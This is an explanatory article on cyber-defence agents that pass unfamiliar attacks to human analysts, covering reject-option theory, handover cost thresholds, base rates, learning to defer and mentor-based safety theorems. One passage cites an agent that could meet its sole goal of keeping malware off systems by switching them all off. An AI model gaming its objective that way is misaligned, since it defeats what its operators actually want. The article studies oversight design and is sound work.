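# Cyber-defence agents that hand unfamiliar attacks to human experts

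## What a cyber-defence agent does and why it might call a human

A cyber-defence agent is software that observes a computer network and chooses defensive actions itself, using a rule, called a policy, that it has at least partly learned. Most security tools only raise a warning and leave the response to a person. An agent also responds, for instance by cutting an infected laptop off from the network, and can do so in seconds. But its training covers only some of the attacks it will meet. For the rest, its designers must either let it act anyway or have it pass the case to a human. Passing the case on is called a handover here; other authors call it "deferral" or "escalation".

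### An office network and the people who watch it

A small accounting firm might have twelve laptops and one file server that holds its clients' tax records, and pay an outside security operations centre (a team and its tools) to watch these systems for attacks. Sensors on the laptops and the network record events such as a sign-in, a program starting or a file being sent outside the firm. When some of these events match a written rule, or differ enough from the usual pattern, the software raises an alert, which is a short record of what happened, where and when, and what triggered it.

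A human analyst works through the queue, investigating alerts and deciding how to respond. The first step is alert triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. If the attack is real, the analyst contains it by isolating a machine, suspending an account or blocking an address. Much of this work goes into false alarms. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour can pick up attacks that nobody has catalogued, but, as Kott, Thomas and colleagues noted in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), they often mistake benign traffic for malicious, and analysts then have to check it again.

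An agent takes over part of that work. One public contest, CAGE Challenge 2, shows roughly the scale at which researchers have tried this. It runs on an Australian simulator called CybORG, and the defending agent guards thirteen computers, as many as the accounting firm has. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, counted 62 observations the agent receives and 158 actions it can take. The agent can keep watching, analyse one machine more closely, remove a malicious program, restore a machine from a clean copy, or set up a decoy. Other training environments let an agent isolate a machine or add firewall rules.

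The stronger actions all do some harm. Restoring the bookkeeper's laptop erases any work done on it since the last backup. Isolating the file server the night before a tax deadline stops the whole firm from working, which might be roughly what an attacker wanted.

### How an agent learns what to do

Most agents in the research literature learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. At each step the agent observes the state of the network, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A defence simulator might subtract a point for every compromised machine and another for every machine that a restore takes offline. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to better totals more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps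 and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nothing outside that sum affects the result. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent that could achieve its only goal, keeping malware off all systems, by switching them all off.

This kind of learning can take millions of rounds, each starting from a reset network, so it has to happen in a simulator, and the agent learns from the simulator's simplified version of a network. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, pointed out that in CAGE Challenge 2 the defender by default sees everything the attacker does. They tried detection odds they considered more realistic, such as a 50% chance of noticing a new user account and a 5% chance of noticing a new session. The odds affected performance, and they warned that an agent trained on the wrong odds might fail in a real network.

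A language-model agent is instead built on a model trained on a very large body of text. Its policy is partly learned and partly written, since an operator gives it instructions in plain language. It reads the alert, calls tools (to look up the bookkeeper's past sign-ins, for example), reads the results, and writes a conclusion, either to close the alert or to escalate it. It needs no simulator of the accounting firm, and it can reason about kinds of attack that nobody specially prepared it for. But its limits are harder to find than those of a reinforcement-learning agent, for which one can at least list the attacks in the simulator.

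### From a NATO workshop to national plans

In 2016 the American military research agency DARPA ran a contest in which computers attacked one another and defended themselves with no human help and almost no machine learning. The idea of a learning defender took shape the following year, when a NATO research group met in Prague. In the workshop's report, edited by Kott and colleagues, Benjamin Blakely and Paul Theron proposed a sequence of stages for an agent's decisions. The agent first tries patterns it learned in advance. If none fits well enough, it tries learning on the spot, and if that yields no acceptable answer, it escalates to a human operator. If it has no link to a human, or no time to wait for one, it skips that stage and searches a few moves ahead, as a chess program does. As a last resort, it enters a fail-safe state that its owners set beforehand.

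The group's work led to a reference design, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher" and divides it into five functions: sensing, planning, collaboration, execution and learning. In collaboration, the agent communicates with other agents or a central command, for example when one of its own functions cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion.

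Practical tools came later, when several defence laboratories and Microsoft published training simulators from 2021 on. The CAGE contests followed. The early entrants were very small. The winner of CAGE Challenge 2 used neural networks with 20,938 adjustable numbers in all, compared with 8.2 million for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. In 2023 Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use, and in 2024 Oesch and colleagues still described such agents as unused in practice. Language models have since changed what people propose to build, as the British plans of 2026 show.

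### What "unfamiliar" means

Suppose the firm's agent has trained only on denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a server with requests until it can no longer answer genuine ones. The agent has learned to monitor traffic volume and block the sources of a flood. Then somebody signs in with the bookkeeper's stolen password and starts copying tax records. The password is valid and the traffic is light. This situation is out-of-distribution for the agent, meaning it is unlike the data the agent learned from.

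A learned policy chooses an action even when the situation is unfamiliar. The main network of the winning CAGE agent has 62 inputs and 36 outputs, one for each action it considers, and a final step turns the outputs into probabilities. Any 62 numbers will produce a choice, and none of the 36 actions is "I don't know". Designers who want that option have to add it. One way is to run a separate monitor alongside the agent that scores how unfamiliar the situation looks and triggers a handover when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have tried this in simulated networks.

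Unfamiliarity is only one way for a case to be hard, however, and arguments about handover often run several together.

The stolen login is an unfamiliar attack: the agent has no useful response to it, and a human probably has one.

If the firm moves its backups to a new cloud service, the file server will start sending gigabytes to an unknown address every night. This change is harmless, but a score that measures only how unfamiliar activity is may rate it as more suspicious than the theft.

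On the night of the tax deadline, requests to the server jump tenfold. The cause could be a flooding attack or ordinary traffic from the firm's clients. The agent has seen plenty of both in training, but they look the same in the numbers it receives, so the attack is hard to judge even though it is familiar. More training of the same sort would not settle which it is, but a phone call to the firm might.

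Finally, a patient thief signs in during office hours and copies only ten files a day so that the attack looks normal. A monitor that looks only for unusual activity would flag the new backups, and also the stolen login if its inputs include sign-ins. It would have no reason to flag deadline night or the patient thief.

Handovers can go wrong in two ways. In a false handover, the agent passes a human a case it would have settled correctly. In a missed handover, the agent settles a case alone and gets it wrong, though a human would have got it right.

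| | The agent's own answer would be right | The agent's own answer would be wrong, a human's right |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent settles the case alone** | Correct and fast; no analyst time spent | Missed handover: the agent ignores the stolen login |
| **The agent hands the case over** | False handover: an analyst checks the new backups, which the agent would have left alone | Useful handover, if the analyst answers in time |

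The table leaves out cases that the human would also get wrong. If the analyst would also have let the patient thief through, the firm has missed an attack, but a handover would not have prevented this. To count either error, someone therefore has to look beyond the agent's own log and establish both the right answer and what the human would have decided.

### Competence against speed

A cyber-defence agent might need to call a human because trained agents often perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. Lohn and colleagues reported that agents tend to fit their particular scenario closely and struggle when the adversary changes tactics or the simulated network changes slightly. Oesch and colleagues added that many researchers test a reinforcement-learning agent in the same environment where it trained, which makes it look more capable than it is. If an agent is competent only in conditions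 like those it trained in, acting in other conditions puts the systems it defends at risk, and it ought to stop and hand over to a human. Lohn and colleagues also observed that human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval either. The evidence on agents comes from small ones in simulators. Language models are competent in a much wider range of situations, but an operator can't tell from that alone where their competence ends.

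Kott argues against relying on a human during an attack. Sophisticated malware may cut or fake the link to a remote centre early on, and there will be no expert on hand in a self-driving car or beside an industrial robot. Even with a working link, he doubts that a supervisor would help. He compares the supervisor to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps out, but is out of practice and slower than the machine. He expects humans to do even worse in cyber defence, because they are poorly suited to handling so much data and such brief events. He thinks people should instead shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, constraints and training examples, and correct it afterwards.

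This is an argument by analogy, and it concerns vehicles and military platforms more than offices like the accounting firm, where the analyst can pick up a phone. Kott still wants humans involved. He asks for a clear protocol for passing responsibility between the agent and a remote centre, because some malware will be too much for the agent. The American edition of the Lohn report, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a broader vision in which agents make high-stakes decisions without prior approval and adapt to conditions they have never seen, while people serve as "choreographers, examiners, coaches and auditors". Most of the experts its researchers consulted nonetheless thought partial autonomy was a necessary step towards that vision.

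On 7 July 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, set out plans for Cyber Shield, a national programme to speed up cyber-defence. The NCSC argues that AI leaves defenders less time to respond because "activities that once took weeks can now take minutes", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. "Red" agents would probe critical networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them, under the control of the organisations that own the networks. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) lists six functions, from scanning British networks to blocking malicious domains nationwide. The first on the list is providing agents that are reliable and explainable enough for users to trust them with significant changes in real time.

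Much of this does not exist yet. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, automated scanning already runs in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not, and the plan has no timeline. The NCSC wrote of "significant delivery challenges". SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) quotes the NCSC acknowledging that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks complete an intrusion in real systems.

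Nearly all the doubts in the press came from security vendors, which have their own products to sell. Michael Adjei of Illumio argued that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defence from reaching machine speed, whatever the agents could do. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that organisations are mostly breached through weak passwords and poor configuration, not the sophisticated attacks the plan focuses on. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on all the findings. Pete Luban of AttackIQ agreed with Jepson about the basics but thought it too risky for defenders to wait for AI-driven attacks to mature. Aubley (2026) was more enthusiastic, and in the opinion piece *Autonomous AI Defense* called for taking AI "off the leash". Adjei's objection bears most directly on handovers, because when a fix takes three weeks to install, ten minutes of an analyst's time adds little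 to the delay.

The two camps are partly talking about different attacks. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, which he attributed to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at scale, not to new methods of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) makes the same point. An agent with the right training may have little need of a human for attacks that are fast and well known. But an attack that defenders know well can still be new to the agent, as the use of stolen passwords, one of the oldest methods, would be to an agent that has only seen floods.

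Not every attack runs at machine speed, either. Lohn and colleagues noted that large files take time to move, and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. Some intrusions leave enough time for a human to step in, but others may leave almost none, like the disk-wiping malware that hit Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion.

Whether handing off the stolen login helps the accounting firm depends on whether the agent, or a monitor beside it, can tell from its inputs that the sign-in lies outside what it learned. It also depends on whether the analyst judges the case better than the agent would have, rather than simply approving its suggestion, and whether the answer comes before the tax records are gone. Waiting can also do harm, depending on what the agent does in the meantime. If it does nothing, the thief keeps copying files. If it suspends the account while the human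 decides, the containment is limited and reversible, but the person locked out may be the firm's own bookkeeper working late.

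## Theory: when a handover is worth its cost

A handover takes up an analyst's time and gives any attacker longer to work, and the analyst may still decide wrongly. It is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to go wrong by itself. Research in pattern recognition established a fairly exact threshold for this likelihood decades before the idea of a learning cyber-defence agent.

### Chow's reject rule

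The standard result belongs to C. K. Chow, who analysed recognition machines that may decline to answer, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). (Chow had begun the formal analysis in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019).) Such a machine assigns each input x to one of several classes or else rejects it. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed amount ε. The machine's best answer is the most probable class, and the chance that this answer is wrong is

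r(x) = 1 − max P(y | x),

where the maximum runs over the classes y. Answering therefore costs r(x) on average, and rejecting costs ε whatever the input. What the machine does with one input has no effect on the cost of the next, so the lowest total comes from taking the cheaper option every time. The machine should reject when r(x) is above ε and answer when it is below. With only two classes r(x) can never exceed one half, because the machine can always pick the likelier class. A rejection that costs more than half as much as an error is then never worthwhile.

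The 1970 paper also showed that one can work out the error rate from the reject rate alone. Suppose raising ε from 0.20 to 0.22 makes the machine answer another 3% of its inputs. Each of those has an error chance of about 0.21, so the overall error rate rises by about 0.6 percentage points. Adding up such steps from ε = 0 gives the whole error rate without anyone checking an answer. But this works only if the machine's probabilities are right, and they may be badly wrong for an attack unlike anything in its training.

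Assigning a numerical loss to a rejection is often hard. A manager may find it easier to fix the share of cases the machine must decide and minimise errors on them, or to fix the tolerable error and maximise the share. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both versions have the same kind of optimal rule. The machine decides cases whose expected loss is below a single threshold and hands over those above it, with at most a weighted coin toss for cases exactly on it. For a fixed share, the machine needs only a score that ranks cases correctly by risk, not accurate probabilities.

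### From rejecting to handing over

Chow's model assigns a fixed penalty to each rejected input and does not consider what happens to it afterwards. In a security operations centre, someone still has to decide the case. They may get it wrong, and the attack continues while they work on it.

Some work on security tools has kept Chow's simpler model. Kawaguchi, Nakatani and Okada (2022), in *IDPS Signature Classification with a Reject Option*, trained a model to grade intrusion-detection signatures (patterns that mark traffic as malicious) as low, medium or high in importance. The model leaves a signature to an expert when its highest score for any grade is below a threshold. When measuring accuracy, they counted every rejected signature as correct, which assumes that the expert never errs. That is defensible for their task, because experts had supplied the right answers in the first place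 and delay does no harm, but it would be a poor assumption for a live attack.

To allow for a fallible and slow human, let q be the chance that the agent is wrong on a case and h the chance that the human is wrong on it. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision, D the damage done while everyone waits for the human, and c the cost of the human's time. If the agent settles the case alone, the expected loss is qL. If it hands over, the expected loss is hL + D + c. Handing over pays when

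qL > hL + D + c,

and dividing both sides by L gives

q > h + (D + c)/L.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the human makes no errors (h = 0) and waiting does no harm (D = 0), so the threshold is c/L.

Suppose the accounting firm has L = 100, h = 0.1, D = 15 and c = 1, with L, D and c in the same unit. The threshold is 0.1 + 16/100 = 0.26. An agent with a 0.2 chance of being wrong about a late-night sign-in should settle the case itself, because its expected loss is 20, compared with 10 + 15 + 1 = 26 for a handover.

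Most of that 26 comes from waiting. Suppose the agent can take a holding action, which is a limited and reversible form of containment, such as suspending the account for a quarter of an hour while the human decides. If this cuts D from 15 to 3 and costs 2 in disrupted service, the handover costs 10 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16 and the threshold falls to 0.16. The agent should now hand the same sign-in to the analyst. Designers build holding actions in several ways, but only the damage the action prevents and the ordinary work it interrupts matter for the cost rule.

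| Situation (L = 100) | h | Cost of waiting, disruption and analyst time | Hand over when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's assumptions: perfect human, harmless wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Handover with nothing done meanwhile | 0.1 | 16 | 0.26 |
| Handover with a holding action | 0.1 | 6 | 0.16 |
| Holding action, attack also new to the analyst | 0.4 | 6 | 0.46 |
| Fast disk-wiping malware, no holding action | 0.1 | 96 | 1.06, so never |

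In the top row, a designer who applied Chow's rule and counted only the analyst's time against a handover would hand over any case with more than a 1% chance of error, and most of those handovers would make matters worse. The bottom row illustrates Kott's argument against waiting for a supervisor. If waiting does nearly as much harm as a wrong decision, the agent should act alone even when it is almost certainly wrong, because a human's answer would come too late to help.

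### When the analyst is out of depth too

The weakest part of the formula is its use of a single number, h, for the analyst's chance of error. An analyst who misjudges one routine case in ten will probably misjudge more when an attack uses a method nobody has seen before. If h rises to 0.4, the threshold with a holding action goes from 0.16 to 0.46. Suppose the agent's chance of error on some new technique is 0.5, no better than guessing, and the analyst's is 0.45. The handover still loses money, because it reduces the expected loss by only 0.05 of L, while the wait, the disruption and the analyst's time cost 0.06 of L. A handover is worth its cost only if q exceeds h by enough to cover those costs, and q and h tend to grow on the same cases.

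q and h don't always grow together. With the firm's stolen password, q is close to 1 but h may stay at about 0.1. A handover is most valuable in cases like this, where the agent's training lacks something that human experts have long known. The case for a handover is weaker when an attack is new to everybody, though a human can still do things the agent can't, such as telephoning the bookkeeper. The values of h here are invented, and measuring real ones requires experiments with analysts.

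The agent also has to estimate q, and the usual estimates cover only part of it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a model to decline to answer. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer from the inputs it has, as on the night of the tax deadline. In novelty rejection, the input lies too far from the training data. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y | X), but not how common such inputs were in training, P(X), so its confidence can stay high on an input unlike any it was trained on. A monitor that models only P(X) will flag unfamiliar inputs even when they are harmless, such as the firm's new backups.

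Such a monitor works as a filter in front of any existing agent, without retraining the agent. But Hendrickx and colleagues warn that a rejector that shares no information with the predictor often performs less well, because it can't use the predictor's actual mistakes. The monitor measures strangeness rather than q, which the cost rule requires.

Two more simplifications matter in a security operations centre. The derivation treats D as a property of the case alone, but D also depends on how many cases are already waiting in the analyst's queue. It also treats cases as independent random draws, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, or trigger enough handovers to hide the important one among them. Theorems on asking for help address what an agent can guarantee under less favourable assumptions.

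### Why rare attacks mean many false handovers

Even with a good estimate for each kind of case, the queue can fill with harmless cases because attacks are rare. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, or attacks of an unfamiliar kind. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how the base rate affects intrusion detectors, starting with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so numerous that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

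For computers, Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each. Grouped in tens, that makes 100,000 events of which two are intrusions. Writing I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)].

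If the detector catches 70% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector far more than its ability to spot attacks does. Every anomaly detector in the published results he compared had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high for his imagined site.

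The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that triggers handovers. Suppose an agent at the operations centre makes 10,000 decisions a day for all its clients, and five of them concern unfamiliar attacks. The monitor catches 90% of these, or 4.5 a day on average. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995 decisions, or about 100. The analysts therefore receive about 104 handovers a day, of which only four or five concern unfamiliar attacks. At 15 minutes each, the handovers take 26 hours a day, which would keep more than three analysts busy full-time.

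For half of the handovers to be real attacks, false flags would have to fall to 4.5 a day, equal to the number of real attacks flagged. That is a false-flag rate of 4.5/9,995, or about 0.045%, some 22 times lower than 1%. The analysts would then get nine cases a day and spend a little over two hours on them. A designer can usually lower the false-flag rate by raising the monitor's threshold, but this also lets more real attacks through, so the monitor would probably catch fewer than 90% of them.

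Unfamiliar attacks are rarer among the cases the monitor doesn't flag, at about one in 20,000, but the monitor still misses one every other day on average.

Under the cost rule, having 22 unnecessary handovers in every 23 is less of a problem than one might expect, provided that losses on harmless cases and real attacks are counted separately. Suppose the agent gets every unfamiliar attack wrong and everything else right. A missed attack causes a loss of 100, as before, and the analyst misses one attack in ten but clears every harmless case. Waiting does damage only if the attack is real, so the earlier D of 15 could be the average of 30 for real attacks and 0 for harmless cases, with each equally likely. A holding action cuts the 30 to 6. Whether or not there is an attack, the holding action adds a loss of 2 from disruption, and the analyst's time adds 1.

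| Daily loss on the flagged cases | 1% wrongly flagged (104 cases) | 0.045% wrongly flagged (9 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent settles them all | 450 | 450 |
| Handover with nothing done meanwhile | 284 | 189 |
| Handover with a holding action | 385 | 99 |

On these figures, handovers are worthwhile even when fewer than one in twenty involves a real attack, because a missed attack does much more harm than taking up a quarter of an hour of an analyst's time. At the higher false-flag rate, the holding action does more harm than good, because a hundred innocent users a day temporarily lose their accounts to slow down four or five attackers. A holding action that looks sensible in a single suspicious case can therefore be a mistake as a general policy. When false flags are rare, the holding action nearly halves the loss, so a better monitor also makes it more worthwhile to act while waiting.

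The table assumes that analysts keep checking cases as carefully at the hundredth as at the first. Axelsson doubted that they would. Computer security had no experiments on this at the time, so he inferred from studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and large ships that when half of all alarms are false, most operators will have "completely lost faith in the device". If analysts start closing cases without reading them, h on the real attacks rises and the savings shrink. At h = 0.5, the handover without a holding action costs 4.5 × (50 + 30) + 104 = 464, slightly more than letting the agent get every unfamiliar attack wrong.

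Later detectors still have this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reran the argument for network packets. He used a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming data a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and a false-positive rate of 0.37%, which was good for a published method. This produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, one shift would need about 37,000 analysts. Nobody would run a centre that way, and Erbacher notes that data grouped into sessions is less of a problem than single packets. But an agent that decides once per sign-in has far fewer chances to be wrong than one that judges every packet, so a false-positive rate means little unless we know what counts as one decision.

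### Sending cases where the human is better

A threshold on strangeness, or on the agent's own uncertainty, sends the analyst the cases that the agent finds hard, which may not be the cases where the analyst does better than the agent. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of error on an encrypted transfer that nobody can read, and the analyst has a 45% chance. On a sign-in from a hotel in Lisbon, the agent has a 15% chance of error, while the analyst, who can check whether the bookkeeper is on holiday, has a 2% chance. A ranking by the agent's uncertainty would send the transfer to the analyst first. If waiting, disruption and time add up to 0.06 of L, the cost rule instead tells the agent to keep the transfer (0.40 is less than 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51) and hand over the sign-in (0.15 is more than 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08).

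Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a way to learn this from data and named it "learning to defer". Their system has a model and a separate human decision-maker, and the model can either answer or say PASS. Training adjusts the model's answers and its choice of when to pass together, so as to minimise the loss of the whole system. In simplified notation that loss is

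Σ [(1 − s) × (loss of the model's answer) + s × (loss of the human's answer)],

where the sum runs over past cases and s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers. Earlier methods in Chow's tradition put a fixed penalty in place of the human's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches coincide if the human does equally well on every case. Where the human's skill varies, they come apart. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting one unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even poorer at it, the model should give its own uncertain answer.

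They tested the idea on partly synthetic data with three kinds of simulated human decision-maker: one accurate, one heavily biased and one inconsistent. They reported that systems with a learned PASS were more accurate, fairer or both. None of the cases involved network attacks.

Training the agent and the handover rule together also lets the agent concentrate on the cases it keeps, because its mistakes on cases it hands over no longer count against it. Some researchers regard this specialisation as the main benefit. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, regard it as a danger, because the agent ends up worst at the cases it expects to pass on, and an expert may not always be available to take them. This objection seems strong for a small firm's operations centre at three in the morning. They also cite theoretical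 work from 2024 which found that training the agent and the rule one after the other can come with similar guarantees, so the safer arrangement may sacrifice little.

A more serious limit for cyber-defence is the lack of data on new attacks. To learn where analysts do better, the system needs past cases with both the analyst's decision and the right answer, and none exist for an attack that has never occurred. The learned handover rule is then also working outside its training data, and may hand the case over or keep it for no good reason. Learning to defer can decide who should handle recurring cases such as the transfer and the sign-in, but a separate monitor still seems necessary for novel attacks, despite its false flags.

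### When there are too few analysts

The calculations so far set no limit on how many cases the agent can hand over. One analyst working eight hours at 15 minutes a case can review 32, but the monitor in the example produces 104. If the analyst picked 32 of them at random, they would review about 1.4 of the 4.5 real attacks. Ranking the cases by expected benefit would do better. Franc and colleagues' result implies that a cap on the number of cases acts much like a higher cost per case, raising the threshold until the handovers fit the time available. The threshold should therefore be higher when fewer analysts are working, such as at night.

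With several analysts of differing skill, the agent must also choose whom to ask. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, methods that consider one case at a time will send that person every case. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system called DeCCaF to deal with this. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and a separate model estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. An optimiser then assigns each case in a batch to the classifier or to an analyst, to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's quota. Only the optimiser uses the quotas, so a change of shift requires no retraining. The model of the analysts can learn from records in which only one analyst looked at each case, which is how most workplaces keep them.

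The team tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts, using a public set of a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from real ones. They invented nine analysts for each of six scenarios, which differed in the number of alerts and in the relative cost of blocking an honest customer. On average DeCCaF cut the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4%. It did significantly better than an existing learning-to-defer method in five scenarios, and neither was clearly better in the sixth. In the scenario closest to the dataset's intended use, with fewer alerts, the cost per hundred cases was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 when cases were assigned at random, 3.63 with the existing method and 3.4 with DeCCaF.

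About half of the improvement over the classifier alone thus came from having analysts at all. In the two scenarios with the lowest penalty for false alarms, the estimates of which analyst would be right ranked the cases no better than chance. Such estimates would probably be even harder to make in cyber-defence, because fraud teams see the same few kinds of decision thousands of times, while an unfamiliar attack has no such record. The optimiser also does not account for the damage done while a case waits. Alves and colleagues mention that the best analyst may get all the hardest cases and so appear to be getting worse, which a manager would notice sooner than the other problems.

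It is tempting to conclude that a centre with enough analysts should have them check everything. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, give a mathematical model in which this lowers the number of attacks stopped. Three layers of detectors together raise an alert on 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review some share p of the alerts, chosen at random, and the system acts on the rest automatically. An analyst confirms 90% of the real attacks under review and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless events. The chance that an attack is finally caught is then

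0.984 × [0.9p + (1 − p)],

and the chance that a harmless event leads to action is 0.143 × [0.05p + (1 − p)]. As p goes from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm probability falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but detection also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885.

The decline follows from the model's assumptions. Every unreviewed alert leads to successful action, so an attack that has raised an alert is stopped unless an analyst dismisses it. Analysts can't find attacks that the detectors missed. Review can therefore only reduce the number of detections, and full review reduces it by a tenth. Under the cost rule, the machine's chance of error on a real attack it has flagged is zero and the human's is 0.1, so handing over such an attack is never worthwhile. The benefit of review comes entirely from the harmless alerts, on which the machine is always wrong.

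Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the share of events that are attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues assume 2%. At that rate, going from 12% to full review means about 17 more missed attacks and about 1,170 fewer wrongful actions per 10,000 events. Leaving aside the analysts' pay, full review is therefore better if a missed attack does less harm than roughly 68 wrongful actions. With five attacks in 10,000 events, as in the handover example, the break-even point is about 2,800 wrongful actions. At the accounting firm, where a wrongful action might lock everyone out of the file server, full review would then be better for nearly any attack.

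Aljumaily and colleagues conclude instead that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Their equations don't support this for fixed detectors. Both probabilities fall in a straight line as p rises, so any weighted sum of the two is best with either no review or full review. An optimum in between would require another factor, such as analysts making more mistakes as their load grows or reviewing the most doubtful alerts first. Aljumaily and colleagues leave the effect of load to future work, and say that their parameters are illustrative and that they have no data from a working centre. They also concede that the result depends on automatic action never failing. If it failed on one real attack in ten, while action confirmed by an analyst always worked, attacks would be equally likely to get through with or without review, and full review would not reduce detections.

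## Theory: what asking for help can guarantee, and how attackers can exploit it

The cost rule treats each case on its own and needs the agent's chance of error, which nobody can supply for a new kind of attack. A separate branch of learning theory covers what an agent can guarantee without that number if it may consult a human, learns from each answer and must never make an irreparable mistake. The results are theorems about abstract learning agents, and none comes from a real network or a language model.

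### An agent with a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that acts over many rounds. In each round it receives an input, such as the readings from one sign-in, and either acts on its own or asks a mentor. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does that. Each action's payoff is the chance, between 0 and 1, of getting through the round without a catastrophe. A catastrophe is harm that nobody can repair, such as the theft of the accounting firm's tax records.

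The agent's score over T rounds is the product of its payoffs, μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, which equals its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, which lets good rounds make up for bad ones in a way that a product doesn't. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a high average payoff, but it has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand rounds.

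Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's. As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should go to zero. In practice, one sees only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was, so the agent never observes its payoffs and learns only from the mentor.

The agent also needs some reason to think that old advice applies to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′

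|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In other words, reusing the advice for x′ in situation x does little harm if the two are close together. If the mentor suspended an account after 40 failed sign-ins, doing so after 41 should be nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do then.

### Why asking rarely can fail

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, any agent that asks about a share of inputs that goes to zero has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. In that worst case, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the inputs arrive at random and the agent knows both L and the full input sequence in advance.

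The proof divides the inputs, which range from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a separate coin toss decides which. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so the danger of each action changes little between neighbouring inputs and local generalisation holds. But the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one.

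Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It can learn the right action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Asking 10,000 questions, one in each section, would have made the agent safe in this example, but in the theorem the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions as the number of rounds increases.

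### When asking is enough

In that example the mentor's answers follow no pattern, but the positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "isolate a machine if its traffic exceeds some level" has a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of level isolates a quiet machine and spares a busier one. A few answers from the mentor are then enough to narrow down the level.

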